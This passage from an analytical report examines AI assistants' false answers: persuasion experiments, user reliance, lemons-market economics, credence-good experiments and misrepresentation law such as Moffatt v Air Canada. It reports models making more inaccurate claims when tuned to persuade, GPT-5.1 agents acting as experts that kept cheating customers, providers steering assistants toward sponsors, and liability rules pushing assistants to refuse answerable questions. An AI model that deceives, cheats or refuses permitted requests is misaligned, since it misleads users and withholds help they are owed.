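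Steering is the hardest cause to measure in commercial products, but researchers have steered models themselves and recorded the effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Another AI model with web search then rated 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

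Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The share fell when the researchers made the models more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to argue with facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

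The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a trained scorer predicts will persuade most (two Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training the same models on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
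| Telling a Llama model to invent information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that lying was not what persuaded people, since an instruction to invent information produced more false claims but no more persuasion. The number of claims is what persuaded them, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods were more likely a by-product of making so many. The experiment is therefore hard to classify under a law that separates steering from hallucination, because the researchers chose the aim of persuading people but, except in the last test, did not choose the falsehoods. A duty against negligent falsehoods would avoid this difficulty, since it would apply to the claims whatever the designer intended.

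The GPT-4o row matters most to regulators because OpenAI made that change itself, for reasons that, as far as outsiders can tell, did not include making the model politically persuasive. Even so, two versions of roughly the same size differed by more than 12 points in the accuracy of their claims. Providers can therefore considerably raise or lower accuracy through post-training. Similarly, the second row shows that training on selected conversations made the Llama models almost five points more accurate.

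Some design choices that affect an assistant's answers protect the user. Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin told Communications of the ACM, for *Would AI Lie to You?*, that a model might avoid medical advice because it could lead to harm, and that what looks like concealment usually reflects how developers designed the system. A rule against giving medical advice puts safety ahead of answering the question, but few people would call it deception if the assistant says that it is declining.

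### How far people rely on the answers

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC wrote in its proposal that consumers accept AI outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time". The FTC attributes the finding to an AI developer. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) traces it to a Forbes column that cited research by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

The FTC's "over 90%" figure very probably comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to analyse 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 signs of skilful AI use. One sign, the user checking important facts and claims, appeared in 8.7% of conversations, so it was absent from 91.3%.

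Anthropic's measure is much narrower than whether users accepted an answer. Its method could detect users who questioned a fact in the chat, but not those who opened another website, asked a colleague or silently rejected the answer. Anthropic warns that people may evaluate answers in ways it could not see. It also counted conversations rather than answers, and some may have contained no fact worth checking, such as requests for help designing a web page. The data show more scepticism than the headline figure suggests, since users questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and pointed out missing context in 20.3%.

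The sample may also understate reliance because Anthropic left out very short exchanges and studied only conversations with several turns, probably by early adopters who were comfortable with AI. Users questioned the model's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they returned to refine an answer, but in only 3.2% of those in which they didn't. The father in case B, who asks one question and then gives his child the medicine, is closer to the second group. Users were also less likely to check facts when Claude produced a document, program or other finished product (5.5%) than when it did not (9.2%). A polished result may discourage checking, but people may also test a program by running it.

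The FTC's figure means that more than nine in ten of these longer conversations with Claude contained no visible fact-checking. This is consistent with widespread reliance but cannot establish it.

In BBC research from 2025, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. The share of people using assistants for news rose from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, to 10% this year, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers. Few users would therefore discover wrong citations, the most common fault in the EBU and BBC test.

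Unlike surveys about trust, the persuasion experiments measured changes in opinion. A conversation moved participants an average of 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side. A month after talking to GPT-4o, they retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift. Conversations were more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point on average. The danger of one speaker holding millions of private conversations therefore seems to come more from the conversation itself than from what the speaker knows about each listener.

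These effects are limited evidence of how much assistants mislead people in ordinary use. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would otherwise choose a long political argument with a machine. The researchers measured opinions about policy, not belief in particular false claims, so accurate claims may have changed participants' minds. The models were also set up to persuade, unlike an assistant that answers a question about refunds, although that assistant's user has less reason to be on guard.

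An error can also harm people who never used the assistant. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The publisher would lose trust because of a mistake it didn't make and might never see.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Providers already display general warnings, such as Claude.ai's notice that Claude can make mistakes and that users should double-check its answers. Anthropic studied conversations on that site and found that users visibly checked facts in fewer than one in ten. The study had no comparison group, so users might have checked even less without the warning. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a permanent warning in small print makes most people careful.

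A permanent warning doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, made a similar complaint about tone, saying that the assistants used the same confident voice whether an answer was correct, out of date or about something that had not yet happened.

People can rely less on an assistant's answer when the assistant expresses doubt about it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions and gave some of them help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine prefaced an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

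Expressing doubt is useful only if the assistant has some idea when it is likely to be wrong, because doubt on every answer would be as uninformative as the small print. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models can report their own doubt fairly well, though a confident model can still be mistaken. Kim and colleagues found that well-placed doubt reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, but some participants still accepted a false medical answer after the engine had expressed doubt about it.

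## The economic argument from buyers who cannot check

General warnings do little to make people check an assistant's answers, but this would matter less if providers took care over accuracy themselves. Defenders of a free market expect them to, because customers abandon products that let them down. The economic case for a legal duty is that customers cannot punish a failure they never notice. It has four steps:

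1. Users cannot judge how accurate an assistant's answers are, even after relying on them.
2. A provider that spends more on accuracy therefore cannot charge more.
3. Providers therefore spend less on accuracy than users would pay for if they could judge it.
4. A law that makes providers pay for false answers would correct this.

### The market for lemons

The argument comes from Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, about a used-car market where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Good cars and lemons then sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars still on sale are worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw their cars.

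In Akerlof's model the market disappears. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x dollars to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is at most p/2, which buyers value at no more than 0.75p. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever p is, and no cars are sold.

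Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated customers lose and the honest business it drives away. He also noted that when buyers judge sellers by the group's average quality, a seller who improves quality raises the whole group's reputation, so competitors get most of the benefit.

Something similar could happen to AI assistants. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a user, and a wrong answer that she believes costs her $2. A careful assistant is right 98% of the time and costs its provider $0.80 an answer, while a careless one is right 85% of the time and costs $0.50. The careful assistant's answers are worth 0.98 × $1 − 0.02 × $2 = $0.94 on average, and the careless one's are worth 0.85 × $1 − 0.15 × $2 = $0.55. Users who could tell them apart would choose the careful assistant, which creates $0.14 more value per answer than it costs to provide,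 compared with $0.05 for the careless one.

Users who cannot tell careful assistants from careless ones, and who think each is equally common, will pay at most the average of $0.745. This does not cover the careful provider's cost of $0.80, so that provider leaves the market or cuts its spending. Once users realise that only careless assistants remain, they will pay at most $0.55. That still covers the careless provider's cost of $0.50, so the market survives but offers only the worse product. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for AI systems, in which each departure lowers the price and causes the next.

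The result depends on the numbers. If the careful assistant cost $0.70, its provider could stay in business at a price of $0.745, although it would still earn more by becoming careless. Many people also use assistants for free, so there may be no price per answer to fall. The problem remains in that case, because accuracy that attracts no extra subscribers or advertisers only adds to the provider's costs.

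### Whether users can judge an answer

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that people can judge by inspection, such as clothes, from goods they can judge only by use, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a customer who has paid for a repair and still worries that the mechanic did unnecessary work or charged for work he never did.

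Assistants produce all three kinds. A programmer knows at once if the code she asked for does not run. The customer in case A learns that the refund rule was invented when she tries to return her coat. The voter in case C discovers the error only when it is too late to register, and the student in case D will probably never discover that his famine history was one-sided. The father in case B may see his child get worse without knowing whether the illness or the dose is the cause.

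Users can therefore judge the accuracy of some answers but not others. Accuracy on one subject is weak evidence of accuracy on another, though a user might reasonably trust an assistant on medicine because it has been right about recipes and code. A provider that wanted a good reputation cheaply would put its effort into the answers that users can check.

A better objection is that users could check many of these answers and choose not to. In the example, a wrong answer leaves the user $3 worse off than a right one, and an even mix of assistants gives a wrong answer 8.5% of the time, so a check that always revealed the truth would be worth about $0.26 to her. Looking up a voter registration deadline costs less than that, so anyone who skips it is arguably taking a known risk. People seldom seem to check, however, perhaps because checking takes more effort than it appears to. The user has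 to suspect the answer, find a better source and understand it.

Providers can make answers easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes that showing users which content is risky and making it feasible to check is more likely than general warnings to reduce reliance on false answers. A link to the official page beside every date and dose would turn some credence goods into goods that users can inspect. A law could require such links without making anyone liable for errors.

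### Reputation and switching

Even if few users notice errors, those few might put enough pressure on a provider to reduce them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a nonprofit research centre, told the FTC in 2026 that users can compare assistants, test them and switch, so providers that repeatedly fail users risk losing them. It noted that Google quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs.

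*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a company honest about quality. It assumes that courts don't enforce promises about quality and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. A company that passes off poor quality as good makes a quick gain but loses its future sales. It will stay honest only if the profit from those sales is worth more than the gain, which requires a price sufficiently above cost. If competition pushes the price of high quality down to its cost, future sales bring no profit and the company will cheat. The competition that ICLE relies on can therefore weaken the incentive to be honest, unless companies keep a margin. Klein and Leffler expected companies to spend that margin on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as brand advertising,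 which buyers can then treat as a sign of quality.

Their reasoning applies to the two assistants. A provider known to be careful could charge up to $0.94, a margin of $0.14, and would save $0.30 an answer by secretly becoming careless. Suppose interest is 1% a month and the provider would lose every customer if exposed. Staying careful is then more profitable if the chance of exposure in any month is above 0.01 × 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1%. Reputation could therefore keep a provider careful even if many errors went unnoticed, which is the strongest point in favour of leaving accuracy to the market.

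The calculation depends heavily on how many customers leave after exposure. If only a tenth left, the chance of exposure would have to be about 21% a month. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers share information about quality at no cost, and noted that a company otherwise needs a larger margin to stay honest. Other customers may never learn of a false answer given in a private chat. Google was embarrassed in 2024 by pictures of people that anyone could see were wrong, but few people would have noticed a slightly inaccurate summary of a tax rule.

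Reputation may also reward the wrong quality, such as flattery, and a famous name does not guarantee honesty. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a study of AI companies that bill by the amount of text processed, cites the car industry's falsified emissions data as evidence that even highly regulated sellers exploit what buyers cannot check. It adds that many smaller AI providers have less reputation to lose.

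### Disclosure, testers and guarantees

A careful provider does not have to wait for customers to discover its quality. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that good sellers will reveal their quality if they can prove it cheaply. In the example, the careful provider would publish proof of its 98%. Users would then assume that a provider without proof was careless and pay it only what a careless assistant is worth. With many grades of quality, the next best seller would have to disclose too, and so on down to the worst.

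Erlei and colleagues give several reasons why this often fails in practice. Sellers reveal favourable facts, hide others and make comparisons needlessly complicated. An AI provider can publicise the benchmark on which its system does well and leave out the system's weaknesses.

Their experiment tested how much partial information helps. It asked 330 people to make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, each of which they could delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, but a third of the bad systems had the same high score as the good ones, as a product might if it did well on tests and badly in use. With six bad systems out of ten, picking at random would be right 45% of the time, worse than the 55% the researchers expected of people working alone. Picking at random among the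 high-scoring systems would be right 65% of the time.

Participants used the labels sensibly, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The labels helped much less when nine systems out of ten were bad. Even when participants could identify the one good system, which was right 90% of the time, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it. Erlei and colleagues fixed the prices and the mix of systems, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to bad systems but cannot show whether careful sellers leave the market.

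Providers' existing warnings do not replace such labels. ICLE quotes terms of service from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and others, which all warn that outputs may be wrong, and infers that reasonable consumers do not expect perfect accuracy. This is probably right, but when careful and careless providers publish the same warning, users cannot learn from it which assistant makes fewer mistakes.

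Independent testers could tell buyers which assistants are truthful. According to research that Erlei and colleagues review, restaurants improved their practices when hygiene grades became prominent, and diners moved to the better-graded ones. Public report cards in health care also changed providers' behaviour, but encouraged them to select patients who would improve their scores. AI tests are similarly easy to game. Many of them reward guessing, so an AI provider could climb the rankings by making its assistant less careful.

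Guarantees are the first remedy Akerlof mentions. A provider could promise users $3 for every wrong answer. This would cost the careful provider $0.06 an answer and the careless one $0.45. Only the careful one could afford it, so the guarantee would identify the better assistant without any new law. Related services have begun to appear. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that insurers have developed products for losses from AI errors and that the four largest accountancy firms are building audits of AI systems.

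Yet the general assistants whose terms ICLE quotes come with disclaimers instead of guarantees. An opponent of liability can take this as evidence that guarantees cost more than they are worth. Another explanation comes from Akerlof's discussion of health insurance for people over 65. When an insurer raises its price to cover the risk, it keeps the customers most certain to need treatment, so there may be no price at which it can sell. Similarly, if only one provider paid for errors, it would attract the users with the hardest questions and those who search for mistakes to claim on. A duty on every provider would spread these users among them. Akerlof defended Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, with the same argument, and it is the best economic reason to prefer a law to voluntary guarantees.

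### Experiments with expert sellers

Economists have tested some of these remedies in a game about credence goods. Each customer has a big or a small problem, equally likely, and does not know which. An expert diagnoses the problem correctly, then chooses between a treatment costing 6, which solves either problem, and one costing 2, which solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. A selfish expert who faces no rules always gives the cheap treatment, which solves the problem for only half the customers on average. In a market of four experts and four customers, theory predicts a total income of 12 without rules and 24 if experts have to solve the problem.

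Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a version of the game with 936 people. Making sellers liable for solving the problem made a large difference. Letting customers see which treatment they had received, or recognise sellers from earlier rounds, made little difference. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often still provided too little. This is direct evidence against relying only on customers' ability to switch sellers.

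In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) replaced both the experts and the customers with copies of GPT-5.1. In single encounters, the markets mostly collapsed unless experts were liable or were told to maximise everyone's total benefit. Over 16 rounds, low prices brought the customers back, but experts who weren't told to consider others kept cheating them, and reputation had small and inconsistent effects. The AI customers focused on the low prices and overlooked how those prices rewarded cheating.

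In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) found that, without liability, human customers were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. In another version of the experiment, human experts could delegate to an AI system and choose its objective. When customers could see the objective, experts who had chosen a considerate one won most of the business, and efficiency rose sharply. When the objective was hidden, the efficiency gain disappeared. This supports a narrower duty to disclose what an assistant is designed to pursue, which is close to the FTC's theory of steering.

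All three experiments fit steering better than hallucination, because the expert always knows the right treatment and chooses whether to provide it. They also make liability look easier to enforce than it is. In the game, liability means an expert cannot leave the problem unsolved, so no customer has to prove anything. Erlei and Meub acknowledge that outside the laboratory it is often impossible to prove an expert's fraud or negligence.

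### How large the payments would have to be

A legal duty replaces that built-in rule with payments after the event, and their size matters. The table adds these payments to the two assistants' costs.

| Per answer | Careful assistant | Careless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 98% | 85% |
| Value to a user, without compensation | $0.94 | $0.55 |
| Cost without liability | $0.80 | $0.50 |
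| Cost with damages of $2 per error | $0.84 | $0.80 |
| Cost with damages of $3 per error | $0.86 | $0.95 |

Damages of $2 cover the user's loss from a wrong answer, but the careless provider can still charge four cents less than the careful one, and users who see no difference between them will buy the cheaper product. Damages of $3 also replace the $1 that a right answer would have brought. The user then ends up with $1 whichever assistant she chooses, so she can pick the cheaper one without judging accuracy, and the careful provider is now the cheaper one.

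The careful assistant becomes cheaper for providers once they pay more than about $2.31 per error on average, which is the $0.30 cost difference divided by the 13-point difference in error rates. With damages of $3, at least 77% of wrong answers would have to lead to payment. If only one in ten did, each payment would have to exceed $23. The argument for liability rests on users not noticing errors, but such users do not sue. Supporters therefore need either much larger payments for the errors that are discovered or a public body that looks for errors itself.

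The law also has to decide who is liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can each reduce it, exempting any of them encourages that company to do too little. In case A, the shop can correct its returns page and the provider can make the assistant consult it, so a rule that makes only the shop liable gives the provider too little reason to do its part. In case B, the father deals directly with the provider, with no deployer involved, so the choice is simpler.

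### When liability makes assistants refuse

Payments for errors also affect which questions an assistant answers. Suppose the provider gains b from each right answer and pays L for each wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right brings in pb − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when

p > L/(L + b)

The provider of a free assistant might gain a cent from an answer. With b = $0.01 and L = $3, the threshold is 3/3.01, or about 99.7%. If the provider earns the cent whether the answer is right or wrong, the threshold is 1 − b/L, which is also about 99.7%.

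The user would want an answer at much lower odds of being right than the provider would. She gains $1 if it is right and loses $2 if it is wrong, so she benefits on average when the chance of it being right is above two-thirds. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth $0.85 to her on average, but the provider expects to lose about $0.14 by giving it, so it would train the assistant to decline. Declining the very hard questions in OpenAI's 2025 comparison is different, because the older model got most of them wrong.

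Such a rule reverses the incentive that benchmarks create. With damages of $3 and a gain of one cent, it works like a test that deducts 300 points for each wrong answer and awards one point for each right answer.

The provider withholds these answers because it earns less from an answer than the answer is worth to the user. If it could charge the full $1 for every answer, its threshold would be 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds, which is where the user would set it. Making providers pay for every error therefore suits a legal research tool sold at a high price much better than a free general assistant.

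A duty of reasonable care would reduce the problem, because a provider that met the standard would owe nothing for its remaining errors and so would have no reason to withhold a 95% answer. In the example, the careful provider's cost would stay at $0.80 while the careless one's rose to $0.95. But the court would need to determine how much care is enough. If providers had to pay for every error, they would make that judgment themselves.

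The law could also excuse a wrong answer that came with an honest statement of doubt. Providers might respond by attaching doubt to everything, but a regulator could test for that by checking whether about nine in ten of the answers an assistant describes as 90% certain are right. A provider that understated or overstated its confidence would fail the test.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

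So far, the person harmed by a wrong answer has been the person who asked the question. False answers on public matters also harm others. If the reader in case C misses the registration deadline, her preferred candidate's supporters lose a vote, even though none of them used the assistant.

Suppose a user asks about politics out of curiosity and enjoys a false answer as much as a true one, so that either is worth $1 to her. She would choose the careless assistant even if she knew exactly how often it was wrong, because it is $0.30 cheaper. Reputation, disclosure and testing work by informing buyers, so they would not change her choice. The harm from false answers here is an externality, meaning it falls on people outside the exchange, and it would remain even if every user could judge every answer.

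The harm to others could still be large. If a false answer made a million people worse off by a thousandth of a cent each, through a slightly worse government for example, the total harm would be $10. The careful assistant avoids 13 errors in every 100 answers at an extra cost of $30, so the care is worth paying for if each error does others more than $2.31 of harm. But the people harmed would not bargain with the provider for that care, because each would save far less than the trouble of joining an agreement, and each would prefer the others to pay. A lawsuit is also unlikely, because the user has lost nothing and nobody else could prove a loss of a thousandth of a cent.

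Evans and colleagues similarly argue against any standard that requires proof of damage. Such a standard would miss people harmed only indirectly and people who never realised they had been deceived, and tracing a statement's effects through many later events would be expensive. These problems give a further reason to judge the statement itself, and that reason becomes stronger as the audience grows.

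The $10 figure is easy to make up but very hard to measure. ICLE also argues that false information can help public debate by provoking corrections. That may happen when a newspaper prints a falsehood and its rivals object, but rivals don't see a private chat. A more serious problem is that true answers also benefit people other than the user. Someone who learns the right deadline and votes helps everyone who shares her views, and the provider earns nothing for it. A law that fined providers for the public harm of false answers, without crediting them for the public benefit of true ones, would push them towards refusing to answer even more strongly than damages owed to users would.

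Refusing to state a voting deadline might do little damage, because the assistant could send the reader to the official election website. But no official website settles the causes of a famine, and a provider's surest way to avoid a fine would be to stop its assistant from discussing them.

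## Misrepresentation law applied to assistants

Courts already make some speakers pay for false statements, so legislators need a new duty for AI companies only where existing law falls short. The closest existing law is misrepresentation, which gives a remedy to someone who acted on a false statement of fact and suffered a loss as a result.

The effect of misrepresentation law depends on whether a statement is about an assistant or made by one. A provider that advertises its assistant as an expert is describing its own product, and the law treats that description like any other seller's claim. When an assistant tells a customer that she can return a worn coat, no employee wrote the sentence, so a court has to decide whose statement it is. One false answer can raise both issues. The father in case B could complain about the dose, or about the advertisement that persuaded him to ask an assistant.

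### What the claimant has to prove

*When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) defines misrepresentation in English law as a false statement by one party, or its agent, that induces another to enter a contract. Claims for fraud and negligence extend the idea to people who have no contract with the speaker. The claimant must always prove that a false statement of fact induced her to act and, if she wants damages, that it caused her a loss. In negligence, she must also show that she reasonably relied on the statement. The claims differ most in what the speaker must have known or believed.

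Both test answers are statements of fact, since anyone can check a shop's returns rule or the safe dose of a medicine. Opinions and vague sales talk usually don't count as statements of fact, but a statement about one's own intentions can. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed from the public, saying the money was for altering their buildings and buying horses and vans, when they wanted it to pay off debts. The Court of Appeal held that their intention was a fact, which they had misstated. A provider that claims to aim for accuracy while secretly training its assistant to favour a sponsor makes the same kind of false statement, even if most of the assistant's answers are right.

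Inducement is fairly easy to prove against an assistant because the conversation leaves a record. The false answer does not have to be the claimant's only reason for acting.

The two cases differ on reasonable reliance. The customer in case A asked the shop about its own rule, which nobody was better placed to know, while the father could have read the packet. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered the point in a draft on AI. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, liability might depend on whether users knew they were talking to a machine and whether the chatbot was well known to hallucinate. Oddly, the second factor would give a provider whose assistant is notorious for mistakes a better defence than one whose assistant is usually right.

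The loss in case A is small. If the coat cost $200 and the customer can sell it for $60 after wearing it, she has lost $140. In case B the loss is the child's injury, which could be severe. If the father notices the error before giving the medicine, he has no claim, however dangerous the answer was.

### Fraud, negligence and the Misrepresentation Act

The English law of fraud still rests on *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tram company's prospectus stated that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses, but it needed the approval of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the prospectus, sued the directors. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the directors because they had honestly expected approval.

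In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". By "careless" he meant indifferent to the truth. A false statement made through lack of care alone falls far short of fraud. The speaker's motive is irrelevant.

Lord Herschell's reckless speaker closely resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, on whom Wachter and colleagues modelled careless speech. A man who invents a medicine dose for a parent, without caring whether it is right, commits fraud if the parent relies on it. An assistant can produce the same sentence without any person having been indifferent to whether that dose was right, so its careless speech is not automatically fraud.

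Before the House of Lords decided *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963, people who suffered only financial loss from careless but honest advice rarely had a claim unless they had a contract with the adviser. In that case, an advertising agency had asked a bank whether one of the agency's clients was financially sound. The bank's reference was careless, and the agency lost money on the client. The judges held that someone with special skill who undertakes to advise another person, knowing that she will rely on the advice, owes her a duty of care. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

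American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 552, people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business are liable to those they meant to guide in business transactions. The section covers only financial loss, and the father was treating his child, not doing business, so it does not help him. Section 311 fits better because it covers physical harm caused by careless false information, including harm to third persons, such as the child, whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger.

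The UK's *Misrepresentation Act 1967* protects people who enter a contract because the other party made a false statement. Under section 2(1), the speaker is liable as if he had been fraudulent, unless he proves that he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made. Suppose a wholesaler's AI assistant wrongly tells a boutique owner that she can return unsold stock, and she buys fifty coats as a result. To escape liability, the wholesaler would have to prove that it believed the statement, which it cannot do because it knew its own rules. The wording would therefore make the wholesaler liable however carefully it had tested the assistant. The drafters cannot have had this result in mind in 1967.

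The customer in case A would probably not use this section. Since 2014, consumers with a right to redress under newer consumer regulations have had to claim under those instead. The regulations let a misled buyer undo the purchase within 90 days without proving that the seller was at fault.

The sums that claimants can recover also differ:

| Claim | State of mind | Who must prove it | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
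| Fraud | Speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it or did not care | Claimant | All loss that follows directly, even if nobody could have foreseen it |
| Negligent misstatement | Speaker failed to take reasonable care | Claimant, who must also establish a duty of care | Foreseeable loss within the scope of the duty |
| 1967 Act, section 2(1) | Speaker lacked a reasonable belief in the statement | Speaker, who must prove a reasonable belief | As for fraud |
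| 1967 Act, section 2(2) | None required | Nobody | At the court's discretion, instead of cancelling the contract |

American courts can add punitive damages for fraud, but under section 552 a claimant can recover only what she lost, not the profit she expected from the deal. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal read section 2(1) literally and applied the fraud measure of damages to an honest speaker. Lawyers have criticised this for punishing carelessness as if it were deceit.

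### How a chatbot's answer became the airline's

The best-known ruling on an assistant's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service. He rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate agent. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

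Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers did not see why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how it had tried to keep the chatbot accurate, and Rivers concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

For damages, Rivers asked what position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. He awarded the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, which he calculated as 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. He made two ten-dollar addition errors, both at Moffatt's expense, so the difference should have been 670.88 dollars by his own figures.

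The decision does not bind any court. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and thought it analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. It may not even be a step, because the chatbot could have been a scripted program with a mistake in its script. Moffatt used it on November 11, 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rivers never learned what kind of system it was.

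Still, his reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A business that invites customers to ask a chatbot questions has chosen how to answer them, and customers cannot see whether a person, a script or a model wrote the reply. The Taskforce's final statement, published in July 2026, supports much the same result in English law. According to the summary in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by the business or on its behalf.

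### When the provider answers directly

Case B has no deployer. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a person. In the Taskforce's view, a company may be responsible if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents that the chatbot's statements are correct. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible.

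A friend who forwards a chatbot's reply is only passing on what the model generated. A provider might say the same of itself, but the description fits it less well, because it trained the model and sells access to it. The provider's argument still has some merit, since the father knows that no one at the company is advising him personally.

Whether the provider owes the father a duty of care is also unsettled. Wong argues in *Chatbots duty of care* that the principles for human advisers should apply, and that the scope of the duty depends heavily on how the provider describes its product. If the provider markets an "intelligent assistant", its purpose may be to offer a service comparable to a human secretary's. That supports a claim by a businesswoman whose assistant gets a meeting date wrong more than it supports the father's, because few people would ask a secretary how much medicine to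 give a child. The father would have a stronger claim against a provider that advertised help with health questions.

Wong also considers letting the assistant's own statements extend the provider's duty, so that a provider whose assistant gives detailed medical advice would be liable for it as medical advice. At the extreme, users could create liability by tricking the assistant into posing as a doctor. Wong expects courts to consider the purpose of all the statements together.

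Even if the provider owes the father a duty of care, he has to prove that it was careless. The Taskforce would look for carelessness in how the provider designed, tested and deployed the assistant, not in the wrong answer itself. The provider holds the test results that could show this. English law also imposes liability without fault for defective products that injure people, but the Taskforce thinks this covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot.

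The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with AI harms. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, had already argued the opposite. The two cases suggest why lawyers can disagree. The law works well when a shop invents a refund, but the father who was given the dangerous answer must prove most of the difficult points himself.

### Whose intention counts

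A fraud claim against the provider in case B would fail because no person intended the false dose. Read literally, however, Lord Herschell's definition of fraud would make every hallucination fraudulent. He held that only an honest belief in a false statement prevents it from being fraudulent, and nobody at the provider believes a sentence that nobody there has read.

The Taskforce avoids this by asking about the people behind the system. A developer or user commits deceit only if they intended the AI to produce the false output, or were reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. A company that trains its assistant to invent merits for a sponsor's product would meet this test. Knowing that some of its assistant's answers are wrong, without knowing which, probably would not be enough to make a company liable for deceit.

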